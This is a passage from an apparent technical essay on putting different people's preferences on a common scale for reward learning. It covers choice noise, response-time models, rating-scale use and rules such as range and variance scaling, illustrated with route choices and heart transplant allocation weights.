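Even a perfect estimate of the common scaling factor wouldn't show which person has stronger preferences, because a larger factor could instead reflect more precise choices. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations are observationally equivalent.

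Their pizza experiment shows how much the choice between them can matter. Of 328 people who each made 32 choices, 24 always chose fresh ingredients and 27 always chose the cheaper pizza when the two options differed in that respect. For someone this consistent, larger fitted weights always predict the choices better, so a sum calibrated by noise could give that person almost unlimited influence. These people may feel strongly about freshness or price, but they may also be following a simple rule to get through the 32 questions.

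Some researchers try to explain scale with other information. Hess and Rose cite studies, including Swait and Louviere (1993), that relate scale to measured features of the person or the choice. They also think additional measurements, such as a second set of responses that depends on the same scale, should make it possible to separate random differences in scale from those in taste. These methods still need an assumption about what the extra information measures. If older people have smaller weights, for instance, they may choose less precisely or care less. Hess and Train warn that when a model links a random scale to a characteristic such as age, the estimate also picks up any differences in taste related to that characteristic.

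Economists often avoid using noise as the unit by calculating how much each person would pay for an improvement. This amount is the weight on the improvement divided by the weight on money, so β cancels. But adding up these amounts treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, which it was not in the tax example.

### Measuring precision when the gap is known

To measure β itself, we need to know how much the options a person is judging differ in quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time trying to pick the bar closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the difference in quality between the bars was the same for everyone, whatever their preferences.

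The slope of the choice curve, which plays the role of β, ranged from 0.45 for the least precise person to 2.70 for the most precise. At the smallest non-zero gap, these slopes correspond to choosing correctly 61% and 94% of the time. If we had treated the choices as preferences and assumed equal noise, we would have concluded that the most precise person cared six times as much about the angle of a bar as the least precise person did.

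This is good evidence that precision can vary a lot between people doing the same task, but weaker evidence about preferences, since eyesight matters more for judging angles than for judging chatbot answers. The sixfold range also compares only the most and least precise of 25 people. The two-type example needs a much stronger claim, that 30% of the population is more than 4.3 times as precise as everyone else. For Ana and Ben, however, a ratio above 1.5 is enough to change the route.

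### Attention and default biases

So far, each person has had a single β. But people may notice an obvious spelling mistake and miss a subtle error in reasoning, even if the second matters more to them. Xing therefore lets precision vary between comparisons and adds a default bias η, such as a tendency to pick the first answer or the one in a familiar format:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = η + β × (gap in reward).

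The reward here is how good the person would think an answer is after considering all the relevant information. Choices between two answers can be close to 50–50 because the answers are almost equally good or because the difference between them is hard to see. A standard reward model assigns the two answers similar rewards in both cases.

If β is the same for all of a person's comparisons and there is no default bias, limited attention only rescales the fitted rewards. If β varies, the fitted rewards can even be in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, three answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the difference between B and C is by far the easiest to notice.

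| Comparison | Gap in reward | β | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The better answer wins a majority in every comparison. But if all three comparisons are equally common, a Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0, so it ranks B first. B has the highest average win rate because it beats C so often.

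We can't fix this by estimating reward, attention and default bias together from the same choices. When A beats B 60% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.4. This fits a reward gap of 1 with attention β = 0.4, or a gap of 10 with β = 0.04. It also fits B being better by 1, with β = 1 and a default bias of 1.4 towards A. Xing proves that for any rewards and any non-negative values of β, some set of default biases reproduces all the choices exactly. Ruling out default biases helps only a little, because any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair still fit, whatever the sizes of the gaps.

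We can still test whether a single reward function explains the choices. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the example they add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Xing ran a similar test on 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would rarely produce as much as 4.2%. Varying attention could explain the difference, but so could disagreement among voters or differences between prompts, as Xing points out.

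### Experiments that could separate them

Changing how people make comparisons can reveal more than collecting more choices of the same kind. The simplest experiment is to show each pair in both orders. If the default bias is only a preference for whichever answer comes first, the log-odds that A wins are η + βΔ when A comes first and −η + βΔ when it comes second. Averaging the two cancels the bias and leaves βΔ. It doesn't remove a bias towards an answer's format, because the format is the same in both orders.

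Xing suggests studying how choices change when people have more time, more information or help from an AI system. Suppose Ana chooses A over B 60% of the time after a quick look and 90% of the time after checking the facts. If there is no default bias and the reward she would settle on after full reflection is the same in both conditions, her precision on this pair has risen more than fivefold. The original result then came from a hidden difference rather than a close call. Help from an AI system is harder to interpret because it could also create a default bias, for example by praising one of the answers.

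Response times and looking times may help too. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing finds that response times carry information about the size of the gap between the options that single choices do not. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as large as the rise from one full level of quality. Attention may create a default bias towards that bar, but people may also look longer at an option they have already started to favour.

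None of these experiments puts Ana's and Ben's rewards in the same unit. To do that, a designer could test both of them on questions where the size of the gap is known, estimate each person's β and divide their fitted rewards by it. If Ben turned out to be twice as precise as Ana, this would cancel the extra weight he had at the start of this section, and the car would take the ring road. The designer would no longer have to assume that Ana and Ben are equally precise, but would have to assume that the ratio of their β values is the same for the test questions as for their own preferences. A taxi driver who judges distances accurately may still be erratic when choosing between a quick route and a beautiful one. Test questions that resemble such choices would be more relevant, but the more an answer depends on what someone values, the harder it is to know the true gap.

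## Calibrating by response times and ratings

Response times and ratings provide evidence about the strength of a preference that a record of choices leaves out. They can improve our estimate of how one of Ana's gains compares with another of hers. Comparing her gains with Ben's requires a further assumption, whichever method we use.

### The chronometric effect

People usually take longer over close decisions than over easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the chronometric effect. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites evidence of it in matters of taste, such as favourite colours, and even in judging which of two numbers is larger. People therefore spend the most time on choices where the least is at stake, apparently because it takes longer to discover that two options are about equally good than to recognise a clear preference.

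Their main theorem deals with choices whose noise could take any form. Without response times, we can't infer anything from such choices about which option is better on average. Suppose someone chooses between 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. An amount x is worth x^α to this person, and α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. The person takes the safe option 60% of the time, but the lottery is worth 0.05 more on average, because the person values it highly when α is high.

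Let D be the gap in reward between options x and y on a particular occasion, and assume that a larger gap, in either direction, always produces a faster choice. The choices of x made by time t are then the occasions when D was above some size m, and the choices of y made by time t are those when D was below −m. The average gap is

E[D] = ∫₀^∞ [P(D > m) − P(D < −m)] dm.

If x is chosen at least as often as y by every time t, the integrand is never negative, so x is at least as good as y on average. We don't need to know the shape of the noise or how quickly response times fall as the gap grows. In the lottery example, the lottery leads among the fastest choices but the safe option leads overall, so we can't draw a conclusion from the theorem, which is better than drawing the wrong one by assuming symmetric noise.

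If the noise is symmetric, we can also use response times to rank the sizes of a person's gaps. Suppose Ana chooses z over x with probability p, where p is above one half. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take the time by which she has made a fraction (1 − p)/p of her choices of z. For p = 80%, this is the time by which she has made the fastest quarter of them. By symmetry, these are the occasions when the gap was more than twice its average, so an earlier time means a larger average gap. If Ana reaches this point later when choosing z over x than when choosing z over y, we can infer that she prefers x to y without seeing her choose between them. To compare her times with Ben's, we would have to assume that they both take equally long when the gap is the same size.

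### Drift, caution and delay

The drift-diffusion model turns times into numbers. While a person decides, evidence for one option over the other builds up at an average rate v, called the drift, with random noise of size s. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold, at +h for one option or −h for the other. If P is the chance of choosing the better option, then

log(P/(1 − P)) = 2hv/s² and mean decision time = (2P − 1)h/v.

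The first equation has the form of the Bradley–Terry model. A person may choose consistently because of a high drift or a high threshold, and the second equation separates the two, since a high drift makes choices faster and a high threshold makes them slower. With s = 1, combining the equations gives

v² = ½ × log(P/(1 − P)) × (2P − 1) / mean decision time.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose the better of two options 88% of the time, but Ana takes 0.76 seconds on average and Ben takes 3.05. Ana's drift and threshold are then both 1, while Ben's drift is 0.5 and his threshold is 2. A Bradley–Terry model with the same β for both people would give them the same gap in reward between the two options.

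*ResponseRank* (2025), which uses signals such as response times to teach reward models the strength of preferences, notes that researchers often model the drift as a multiple of the gap in reward. If we call that multiple m, the choice precision is β = 2hm/s². Response times let us remove the effect of h but not that of m, so knowing the drift still doesn't tell us the size of the reward gap.

The table applies this to the minority in the earlier two-type example, who almost always reject an answer that the majority mildly like. The noise s is 1 throughout, and the units of time are arbitrary.

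| Why the minority reject the answer | Reward | m | h | Rejections | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They strongly dislike it | −10 | 1 | 0.5 | 99.995% | 0.05 |
| They mildly dislike it and are very cautious | −1 | 1 | 5 | 99.995% | 5 |
| They mildly dislike it and easily see the difference | −1 | 10 | 0.5 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

Response times distinguish the cautious minority, who take a hundred times as long to respond, but the other two groups still behave identically. A taxi driver who instantly spots the quicker route may belong to the last group.

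The noise, s, has the same effect as m. Donkin, Brown and Heathcote, in *The overconstraint of response time models*, explain that multiplying the drift, threshold and noise by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged, so researchers by convention set s to 0.1 or 1. For one person this is only a choice of units, but van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, warn that using the same value for every participant is a strong assumption about how people differ. They simulated 20 people doing a detection task in which an outside factor affected how much evidence each person required. When they fixed the noise at 1 for everyone, the analysis found this effect. When they fixed the strength of the signal instead, the same data suggested that the factor mainly affected the noise. They make a similar point about experiments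 with rewards, where 100 points need not be worth the same to every participant.

Recorded times also include delays unrelated to the comparison, such as reading the options and pressing a key. If Ana had an extra second of delay and we counted it as decision time, her estimated drift would fall from 1 to 0.66. A slow reader would therefore seem to have weaker preferences. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2019) lists bias towards one response as another quantity that these models try to separate from caution and delay. To compare people's drifts, we need to estimate each person's threshold, delay and bias, or assume that these are equal across people. To compare their rewards, we must also assume that m/s is the same for everyone.

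### Response times in reward learning

Much recent work on reward learning aims to learn more from each comparison. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The choices are almost all the same, but a customer who skips a product slowly probably dislikes it less than one who skips it at once. The paper scores each choice as +1 or −1 and divides the average choice by the average decision time, which gives v/h. It then fits a reward function to these ratios by linear regression.

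The paper tested this method by fitting a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets and simulating how an algorithm would search for that person's favourite option within a limited time. Using response times consistently reduced the chance of recommending the wrong option, and the benefit was greatest when preferences were strong. Leaving the delay in the recorded times made little difference. According to the paper, response times may be less reliable for online workers, whose attention varies.

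These gains help us learn about one person. The threshold h doesn't affect the order of that person's options, but it matters when we add rewards across people, because choices alone give 2hv and the paper's method gives v/h. Suppose Ana and Ben care equally about their routes and differ only in their thresholds, with Ben's twice as high as Ana's. Adding rewards fitted to choices gives Ben twice Ana's weight and leads to the river road, as before. Adding rewards fitted by the new method gives him half her weight and leads to the motorway. Adding estimates of v itself would lead to the ring road, provided that m and s are the same for both passengers.

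*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to reward models built from neural networks. Its training loss prevents small errors in the model of response times from biasing the rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that must infer a new person's rewards from a few examples. It proves that labels alone are not always enough to do this, and that adding response times overcomes this limitation. In its model, everyone has thresholds of +½ and −½.

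*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* studies anonymous data, where the average reward cannot be recovered from pooled choices alone. It gives each choice a score based on the decision time t. The score's size is close to h/t when t is very short and falls towards zero when t is long, and its sign is negative if the person picked the second option. The expected score for a person with drift v is exactly v, so the average score recovers a population's average drift, even if each person chooses only once.

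Suppose that in the two-type example the minority strongly dislikes the answer and the majority has a reward of +1 with the same m and h. People who choose the answer take 0.23 units of time on average, and those who reject it take 0.12, because most rejections come from the minority. If everyone instead valued the answer at +0.047, the win rate would still be 51%, but both choices would take 0.25 units. The scores would average −2.3 in the divided population and +0.047 in the uniform one.

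This is a substantial advance in using anonymous data, but it still compares people by assuming that their choices are equally noisy. The paper treats the drift as the reward itself and assumes one threshold for all labellers, which it likens to a common temperature (1/β) in the Bradley–Terry model. Its method can estimate that threshold and a shared delay from the response times. If thresholds vary, the estimate approaches the lowest one in the population. Estimating a separate threshold for each age group or type of task would help, but it wouldn't account for differences within a group.

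The paper also used data from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment on the same day and a larger one up to a year later. The target was the average of separate Bradley–Terry fits to each participant. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method's estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to this target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, which reduced the angle of error from about 6.5° to 3.6°. The target gives cautious people more weight, so the experiment does not test whether the method compares people's rewards correctly.

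### Comparing groups by speed

*Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) explicitly uses response times to compare people. Each person in a survey chooses once between x and y. Let H(t) be the share of a group that has chosen x by time t minus the share that has chosen y. If H is higher for group A than for group B at every t, then A prefers x to y by more on average. This follows from the integral for E[D], provided each time t corresponds to the same gap m in both groups.

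Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani first tested the method on 1,102 people in the UK, using questions with predictable answers. When people judged which of two lines was longer, 49% were right if the lengths differed by 2%, and 97% were right if they differed by 10%. The method correctly found a stronger "preference" for the longer line when the difference was 10%. It also found that Labour supporters were more in favour of donating to their own party than Conservative supporters were, although both groups preferred to keep the money. A second survey asked 1,202 people about 22 political and social questions. For almost 40% of the questions, the method contradicted a significant difference in how often two groups chose an answer. The researchers suspect that in several of these cases people had given the answer that seemed socially acceptable.

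The comparison is valid only if response time relates to reward in the same way in both groups. If older people answer more slowly for reasons unrelated to their preferences, the method may underestimate how much they care. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suggest adjusting for the effect of age, or dividing each person's response time by their time on a control question. This can correct for general slowness, but someone who answers a control question quickly may still be slow to see which of two policies they prefer.

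They also acknowledge that averaging utility across people requires comparable units. The lottery example shows how much the units matter if we treat it as a population in which each person has a different α. Under the formula x^α, winning 1 is worth 1 to everybody, and the lottery has the higher average utility. If we instead rescale each person's utility so that winning 20 is worth 1, nobody's choice changes, but the safe option now averages 0.096 and the lottery 0.05. Assuming a common relationship between speed and utility amounts to choosing one of these scales, and we can't tell from people's choices whether it is the right one.

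### Ratings and how people use the scale

A rating provides a number directly. If Ana gives the motorway 9 out of 10, the ring road 7 and the river road 4, she has told us how good each route is and how large the differences are. We don't need a model of her mistakes, but we have to assume that a step from 4 to 5 means as much to her as a step from 8 to 9.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) tests how much the assumption that people use rating scales evenly matters in research on wellbeing. In its experiments, people departed only mildly from even use. The paper then re-estimated more than 40,000 coefficients from over 80 economics papers. Departures of that size rarely changed whether something appeared to raise or lower wellbeing, but they made estimates of the relative sizes of effects unreliable. A designer weighing one person's large gain against several small losses needs those relative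 sizes.

Even if everyone uses the scale evenly, people may use different parts of it. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) models this with two numbers for each person, which The Unjournal, a research evaluation service, describes as a "shifter" and a "stretcher". The shifter is where someone centres their ratings, and the stretcher is how widely they spread them. These correspond to the offset and scale of a reward function, so only the stretcher affects which option has the highest total.

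Suppose Ben spreads his ratings less widely than Ana.

| Route | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Total | Total with Ben's ratings doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 9 | 5 | **14** | 19 |
| Ring road | 7 | 6.2 | 13.2 | **19.4** |
| River road | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 |

The raw ratings favour the motorway. To find out whether Ben cares less or just avoids extreme numbers, we could use calibration questions, which ask everyone to rate the same things. Ana and Ben could each read about a stranger's smooth trip and a stranger's hour in a traffic jam, and rate how good each journey was for the stranger. If Ana answers 9 and 3 while Ben answers 7 and 4, the same difference is six points on her scale and three on his. Doubling his ratings puts them in her units, and the car then takes the ring road.

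Such descriptions are called anchoring vignettes. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed them in the early 2000s, partly to compare survey answers between countries. In their best-known example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, but correcting for how each group rated the vignettes reversed the order.

The correction assumes that people use the scale for themselves in the same way as for the stranger, and that everyone takes the description to mean the same level of wellbeing. The second assumption is doubtful for Ana and Ben. If Ben finds traffic jams less unpleasant than Ana does, he may imagine that the stranger does too. His smaller gap would then reflect his view of traffic, and doubling his ratings would overstate how much he cares. A question with a measurable answer, such as how dark a grey square is, avoids this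 problem but assumes that people spread their ratings of squares in the same way as their ratings of journeys.

### Are ratings comparable by default?

Correcting ratings is worthwhile only if people use the scale differently enough to matter. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, asks whether "my 6/10" is the same as "your 6/10", and attributes much of the doubt to a lack of research on how people choose their answers. One reason to accept ratings as they stand is that people learn from one another what counts as a good score. Another is that differences in stretchers, like differences in choice precision, can cancel in a large group if they are unrelated to what people want.

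Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who uses only a few prominent values on a life-satisfaction scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Someone who would otherwise answer 8 may round up to 10, so if less educated people round more often, their average can look too high. Barrington-Leigh argues that this rounding helps to explain why studies that adjust for income find that education has little or even a negative effect on life satisfaction, and that it has led researchers to underestimate the benefit of extra income. Calibration can also change comparisons of wellbeing between groups, according to The Unjournal's outline of the work by Benjamin and colleagues.

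Response times can also reveal differences that ratings hide. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, confirmed in an online survey that the chronometric effect applies to questions about happiness. Among people who all describe themselves as happy, those who answer quickly are probably further above the point where they would have chosen a lower answer. The response times supported the usual statistical assumptions for some common questions but not for others. To compare two people by their response times, we would still have to assume that both place the boundary between answers at the same level of happiness, and that their speed depends on the distance from it in the same way.

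## Calibrating by range, variance or total

A designer can calibrate rewards without evidence from choice noise, response times or ratings by giving everyone's rewards the same spread. If Ben's fitted rewards are twice as large as Ana's only because he chooses more precisely, dividing each person's rewards by that person's spread removes the difference. The designer then has to decide how to measure spread, and over which options.

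### Four measures of spread

The most common rules are these:

- Range scaling sets a person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1.
- Variance scaling divides a person's values by their standard deviation across the options, so that their variance is 1.
- Total scaling sets the worst option to 0 and makes the values of all the options add up to 1.
- Norm scaling applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features. It gives everyone's list of weights the same length.

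None of these rules changes anyone's preferences between options or lotteries, but they can lead to different group decisions. Suppose there are four new options, A, B, C and D. Ana values A at 1, B at 0.05, and C and D at 0. Ben values B and C at 1, and A and D at 0.

| Rule | Ana's values divided by | Ben's values divided by | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1.05** |
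| Variance | 0.43 | 0.5 | **2.35** | 2.12 |
| Total | 1.05 | 2 | **0.95** | 0.55 |

Option C always does slightly worse than B, and D always comes last. Option A wins whenever the ratio of Ben's scaling factor to Ana's is below 0.95. This ratio is 1 under range scaling, about 0.85 under variance scaling and about 0.53 under total scaling.

### The axioms behind range scaling

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive range scaling from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The only rule that satisfies their axioms, which they call relative utilitarianism, scales each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up.

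Dhillon and Mertens mainly drop the part of Arrow's independence condition that stops society from responding to how strongly people feel. Dropping it is hard to avoid if preferences are the only evidence, because saying that Ana strongly prefers A to B requires comparing both options with something else, which full independence rules out.

The condition that survives is that removing a redundant option must not change how society ranks the rest. An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the other options that everyone finds exactly as good. To see how this leads to range scaling, we can add an option F that is best for both Ana and Ben. Each of them then finds B exactly as good as a 5% chance of F and a 95% chance of C, so B is redundant. Without B, the values for Ana and Ben are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for C, (0, 0) for D and (1, 1) for F. Swapping Ana and Ben has the same effect as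 swapping the labels A and C. If society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of these values, and the names of people and options don't matter, the two weights must be equal. Putting B back can't change the weights, so B's total is 1.05 and A's is 1.

Dhillon (1995) derives the same rule from a different set of axioms in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*. The Extended Pareto axiom applies the Pareto condition to groups, so that if two separate groups each prefer x to y, the combined group does too. The other axioms are anonymity and a weak form of independence.

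These theorems give range scaling a stronger basis than the convenience of using 0 and 1. But they don't show that Ana and Ben gain equally when each moves from their worst option to their best. The rule treats those gains as equal because it uses only preferences, and nothing in those preferences distinguishes the two people.

### What counts as an equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue for variance scaling in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people, whose units are as arbitrary as a theory's. They aim to give everyone an equal say, which they define in two ways.

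One definition is geometric. Treat a person's values as a point with one coordinate for each option. Someone who values every option equally has no influence on the decision, so we can measure a person's say by the distance to the nearest point of this kind. For Ana, that point gives every option 0.2625, the average of her values, and the distance is

√(0.7375² + 0.2125² + 0.2625² + 0.2625²) ≈ 0.85.

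For Ben, the distance is 1. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving everyone the same distance amounts to variance scaling. Other measures of distance give other rules. Counting only the largest difference in any coordinate gives range scaling, and adding up the differences gives a rule based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find ordinary distance the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that this isn't decisive.

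The other definition comes from voting. Suppose many people have already submitted their values and Ben knows nothing about what they want. His own values add a small amount vⱼ to the total for each option j. By symmetry, this changes each option's chance of winning in proportion to vⱼ − v̄, where v̄ is the average of his submitted values. If his true values are uⱼ, with average ū, his expected gain is proportional to

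Σⱼ (uⱼ − ū)(vⱼ − v̄).

When he submits his true values, this sum is their variance times the number of options. Everyone therefore gains the same amount from taking part, in scaled units, only if everyone's values have the same variance. To equalise how often each person changes the result, rather than how much they gain, we have to equalise the average absolute difference between two options. Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets this average as the amount a person would pay, on average, to move from the worse to the better of two outcomes drawn at random. Variance scaling doesn't fit this interpretation because it depends on squared differences.

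Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to range scaling because it ignores everything between the extremes. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism that allows for outcomes as bad as ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that sorts acts into permissible and forbidden, and forbids lying. Range scaling makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Under range scaling, Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer to save her family, even though she is almost certain that she should. Range scaling also gives Ben an advantage over Ana, though a milder one. He puts every option at one extreme or the other, so he has a full gap of 1 between the options in four of the six possible pairs, while Ana has a large gap in only three.

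Total scaling is like giving everyone the same number of points to divide among the options. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sen proposed it in 1970 to show that range scaling isn't the only rule that looks fair. Its weakness is that it favours people who like only one option over people who dislike only one. Someone who values four options at 1, 0, 0 and 0 keeps those values, but someone who values them at 1, 1, 1 and 0 ends up with 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. The second person's wish to avoid the bad option therefore counts a third as much as the first person's wish to get the good one. Range and variance scaling give the two wishes equal weight.

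All these rules face the objection that giving people an equal say differs from giving them equal concern. If Ana could lose her job and Ben only wants a prettier view, equalising their spreads hides how much more Ana has at stake, which is the most important fact about the decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate three claims that a defender might make: that people's spreads really are equal, that they differ but it would be unfair to let people with very strong preferences dominate, or that there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger and the group needs some reasonable way to decide. The objection is strongest against the first claim. A defender who makes the second openly accepts that Ana's higher stakes get no extra weight, which may be reasonable for a shared decision among people who don't trust one another's reports.

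### Options that nobody wants

If we add an option E, worth 0 to Ana and −1 to Ben, nobody would choose it, since D is just as good for Ana and better for Ben. But Ben's values now range from −1 to 1, so range scaling halves the differences between his other values and gives him less influence on the total. His values for A, B, C and D become 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Option A now totals 1.5 and B totals 1.05, so the group switches from B to A.

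Anyone who controls the list of options can exploit this. A developer who wants Ana's favourite to win only has to add an option that is terrible for Ben, without ever carrying it out.

Variance scaling still picks A after we add E, but listing an option twice can make that option lose. Suppose we remove E and list A twice, perhaps because the car could drive the same route in either of two lanes. Ana's standard deviation rises from 0.43 to 0.48, while Ben's falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Option B now totals 2.14 and A, Ana's favourite, totals 2.07, so B wins. Total scaling also switches to B. Range scaling isn't affected, because a copy never changes the best or worst value.

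Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares five rules on tests of this kind, treating each possible policy as an option. Only range scaling passes them all. In one test, policies can respond to information that nobody cares about. Suppose half of a car's trips matter only to Ana and half only to Ben, and each trip can go well (1) or badly (0) for that person. If a policy makes one choice for all of Ben's trips, his expected return is 0 or 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across policies. Now suppose a policy can choose separately depending on whether the car ahead is red or blue, which are equally likely. A random policy often does well in one case and badly in the other, so Ben's standard deviation falls to 0.18. Variance scaling then increases his influence by 41%, although nothing that matters to him has changed. Range scaling isn't affected, because the best and worst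 policies still give him 0.5 and 0.

A defender of variance scaling can reply that each option should be given a probability. If the two copies of A share the probability that the single A had, every variance stays the same. This works, but someone must decide which options are copies of each other and how likely each one is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the probabilities that the decision-maker assigned before learning anything about the world. These don't change from one decision to the next, but it is hard to see how a designer would write them down.

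We can also apply each rule within a single decision or across all the decisions a group may face. Scaling within each decision is simpler, but it treats every decision as equally important to everyone and can produce cycles. When there are only two options, all these rules make the gap between them the same size for each person, so the sum is a majority vote. If three passengers rank three routes ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Scaling across decisions avoids this cycle and lets some decisions matter more to Ana than to Ben. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer it for these reasons but concede that it is much harder to use. They say they are defining the right decision and leaving open how to find it, so their account is less useful to a designer than to a philosopher.

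### Policies and chatbot answers

Ana and Ben could at least agree on a list of four routes. But a robot with 10 states and 4 actions has more than a million deterministic policies, and nobody can list every possible answer to a chatbot prompt. Developers have to estimate each person's spread from a sample of policies or answers, so the scale depends on how they draw that sample.

Range scaling is especially sensitive here to whether a sample includes rare answers. Suppose a chatbot gives answers of types A, B, C and D about equally often, and an answer of type E once in a thousand times. A sample of 100 answers includes E about 10% of the time, while a sample of 5,000 includes it 99% of the time. Range scaling will therefore usually recommend B after the small sample and A after the large one. The rare answers hardly affect Ben's standard deviation, which rises from 0.500 to 0.502. A commenter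 on Armstrong's post argues for variance on these grounds, and adds that someone could exploit a rule that depends on listing every policy. But rare answers can cause problems for variance too. If E were worth −100 to Ben, his true standard deviation would be 3.2, but most samples of 100 would not include E and would greatly underestimate it.

The source of the sample also matters. Developers might measure everyone's variance on the chatbot's own answers, which change as they train it. Suppose they train it to give A 85% of the time and the other three answers 5% each. Ana's standard deviation is now 0.35 and Ben's is 0.30, so after rescaling B has the higher total. If the developers then train the chatbot to give B 85% of the time, Ana's standard deviation falls to 0.21 while Ben's stays at 0.30, and A has the higher total again. The training could alternate between the two answers indefinitely.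 The developers can prevent this by measuring variance on a fixed set of answers, or by using anchors chosen independently of the options, but they have to justify that choice.

Applying these rules to the rewards for single steps is meaningless when the rewards are inferred, because potential shaping can change the range of those rewards without changing the behaviour they predict. Two of the reward functions that fitted the cat's behaviour perfectly, with the same amount of noise, had single-step rewards with ranges of about 1.4 and 18. Setting both ranges to 1 would give the cat 13 times as much influence under one as under the other. Scaling the expected returns of whole policies from a given starting state avoids the problem.

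A similar complication arises with chatbots. Comparing answers to the same prompt leaves an unknown constant for each prompt, so we can't calculate the variance of a person's rewards across all answers to all prompts. We can calculate the variance within each prompt if we know the person's β, and an unknown β cancels when we rescale. Developers can average these variances and divide the person's rewards by the square root of that average. This is a version of scaling across decisions, and it still lets some prompts matter more to one person than to another.

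### Averaging weights for heart transplants

Norm scaling looks harmless with only one person. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare hypothetical results of American policies for allocating donor hearts. Each result had six measures, including life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance a heart travels. After about 40 comparisons per person, an algorithm estimated how much weight each person gave each measure.

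Doubling all of a person's weights leaves every comparison the same, so the algorithm needs a convention to fix their scale. Zilberstein and colleagues make either the weights or their squares add up to 1. They call these conventions equivalent, which is true for a single person because both describe the same preferences.

The two conventions are no longer equivalent when we average across people. Suppose Ana cares only about life years, so her weight is 1 under both conventions. Ben cares equally about all six measures. Each of his weights is 1/6, or about 0.17, if the weights add up to 1, and 1/√6, or about 0.41, if their squares do. The second convention therefore gives him about 2.4 times as much influence relative to Ana as the first does. Suppose also that a reform improves life years by 0.1 and worsens each of the other five measures by 0.1, with every measure on a scale from 0 to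 1.

| Convention | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 0.100 | −0.067 | **0.033** |
| Squares add up to 1 | 0.100 | −0.163 | **−0.063** |

The group adopts the reform under one convention and rejects it under the other, even though no answer to any comparison has changed.

Making the weights add up to 1 is the same as range scaling over an imaginary list of policies that includes one with the best possible score on every measure and one with the worst. Making their squares add up to 1 is equivalent to variance scaling if the measures vary independently and by equal amounts. Both conventions also depend on where the designers put 0 and 1 on each measure. If they doubled the span of miles between 0 and 1, everyone's weight on distance would double before scaling, and people who care about distance would lose influence on everything else.

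Zilberstein and colleagues recognise that averaging requires a common convention. Their appendix averages lists of weights whose squares add up to 1 and mentions the other convention as an alternative. The main text reports average weights of 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for distance, on the scale where the weights add up to 1. They describe averaging as maximising total welfare. This is correct for the scaled utilities, but for people's actual welfare it is correct only if the convention puts everyone's welfare in the same unit.

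How much this matters depends on which policies we compare. In simulations with data from 2019, the policy trained on the averaged weights did better than the current American policy on every measure except distance. For example, it raised life years gained per donor from 4.5 to 10.1. Almost any way of averaging would favour the trained policy over the current one unless distance had a large weight. Its advantage over a simple policy that always picks the patient with the most life years to gain is less secure. The simple policy gained slightly more life years and gave transplants to a larger share of patients within a year, while the trained policy gave transplants to more disadvantaged patients. On the averaged weights, the trained policy scored 0.441 and the simple policy scored 0.430. A difference that small could depend on how much influence the convention gives to people who care about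 many things.

### The exaggeration that remains

Rescaling stops one kind of exaggeration. If Ben multiplies all his values by ten, each of these rules cancels the factor of ten. But he can still change the relative sizes of his values.

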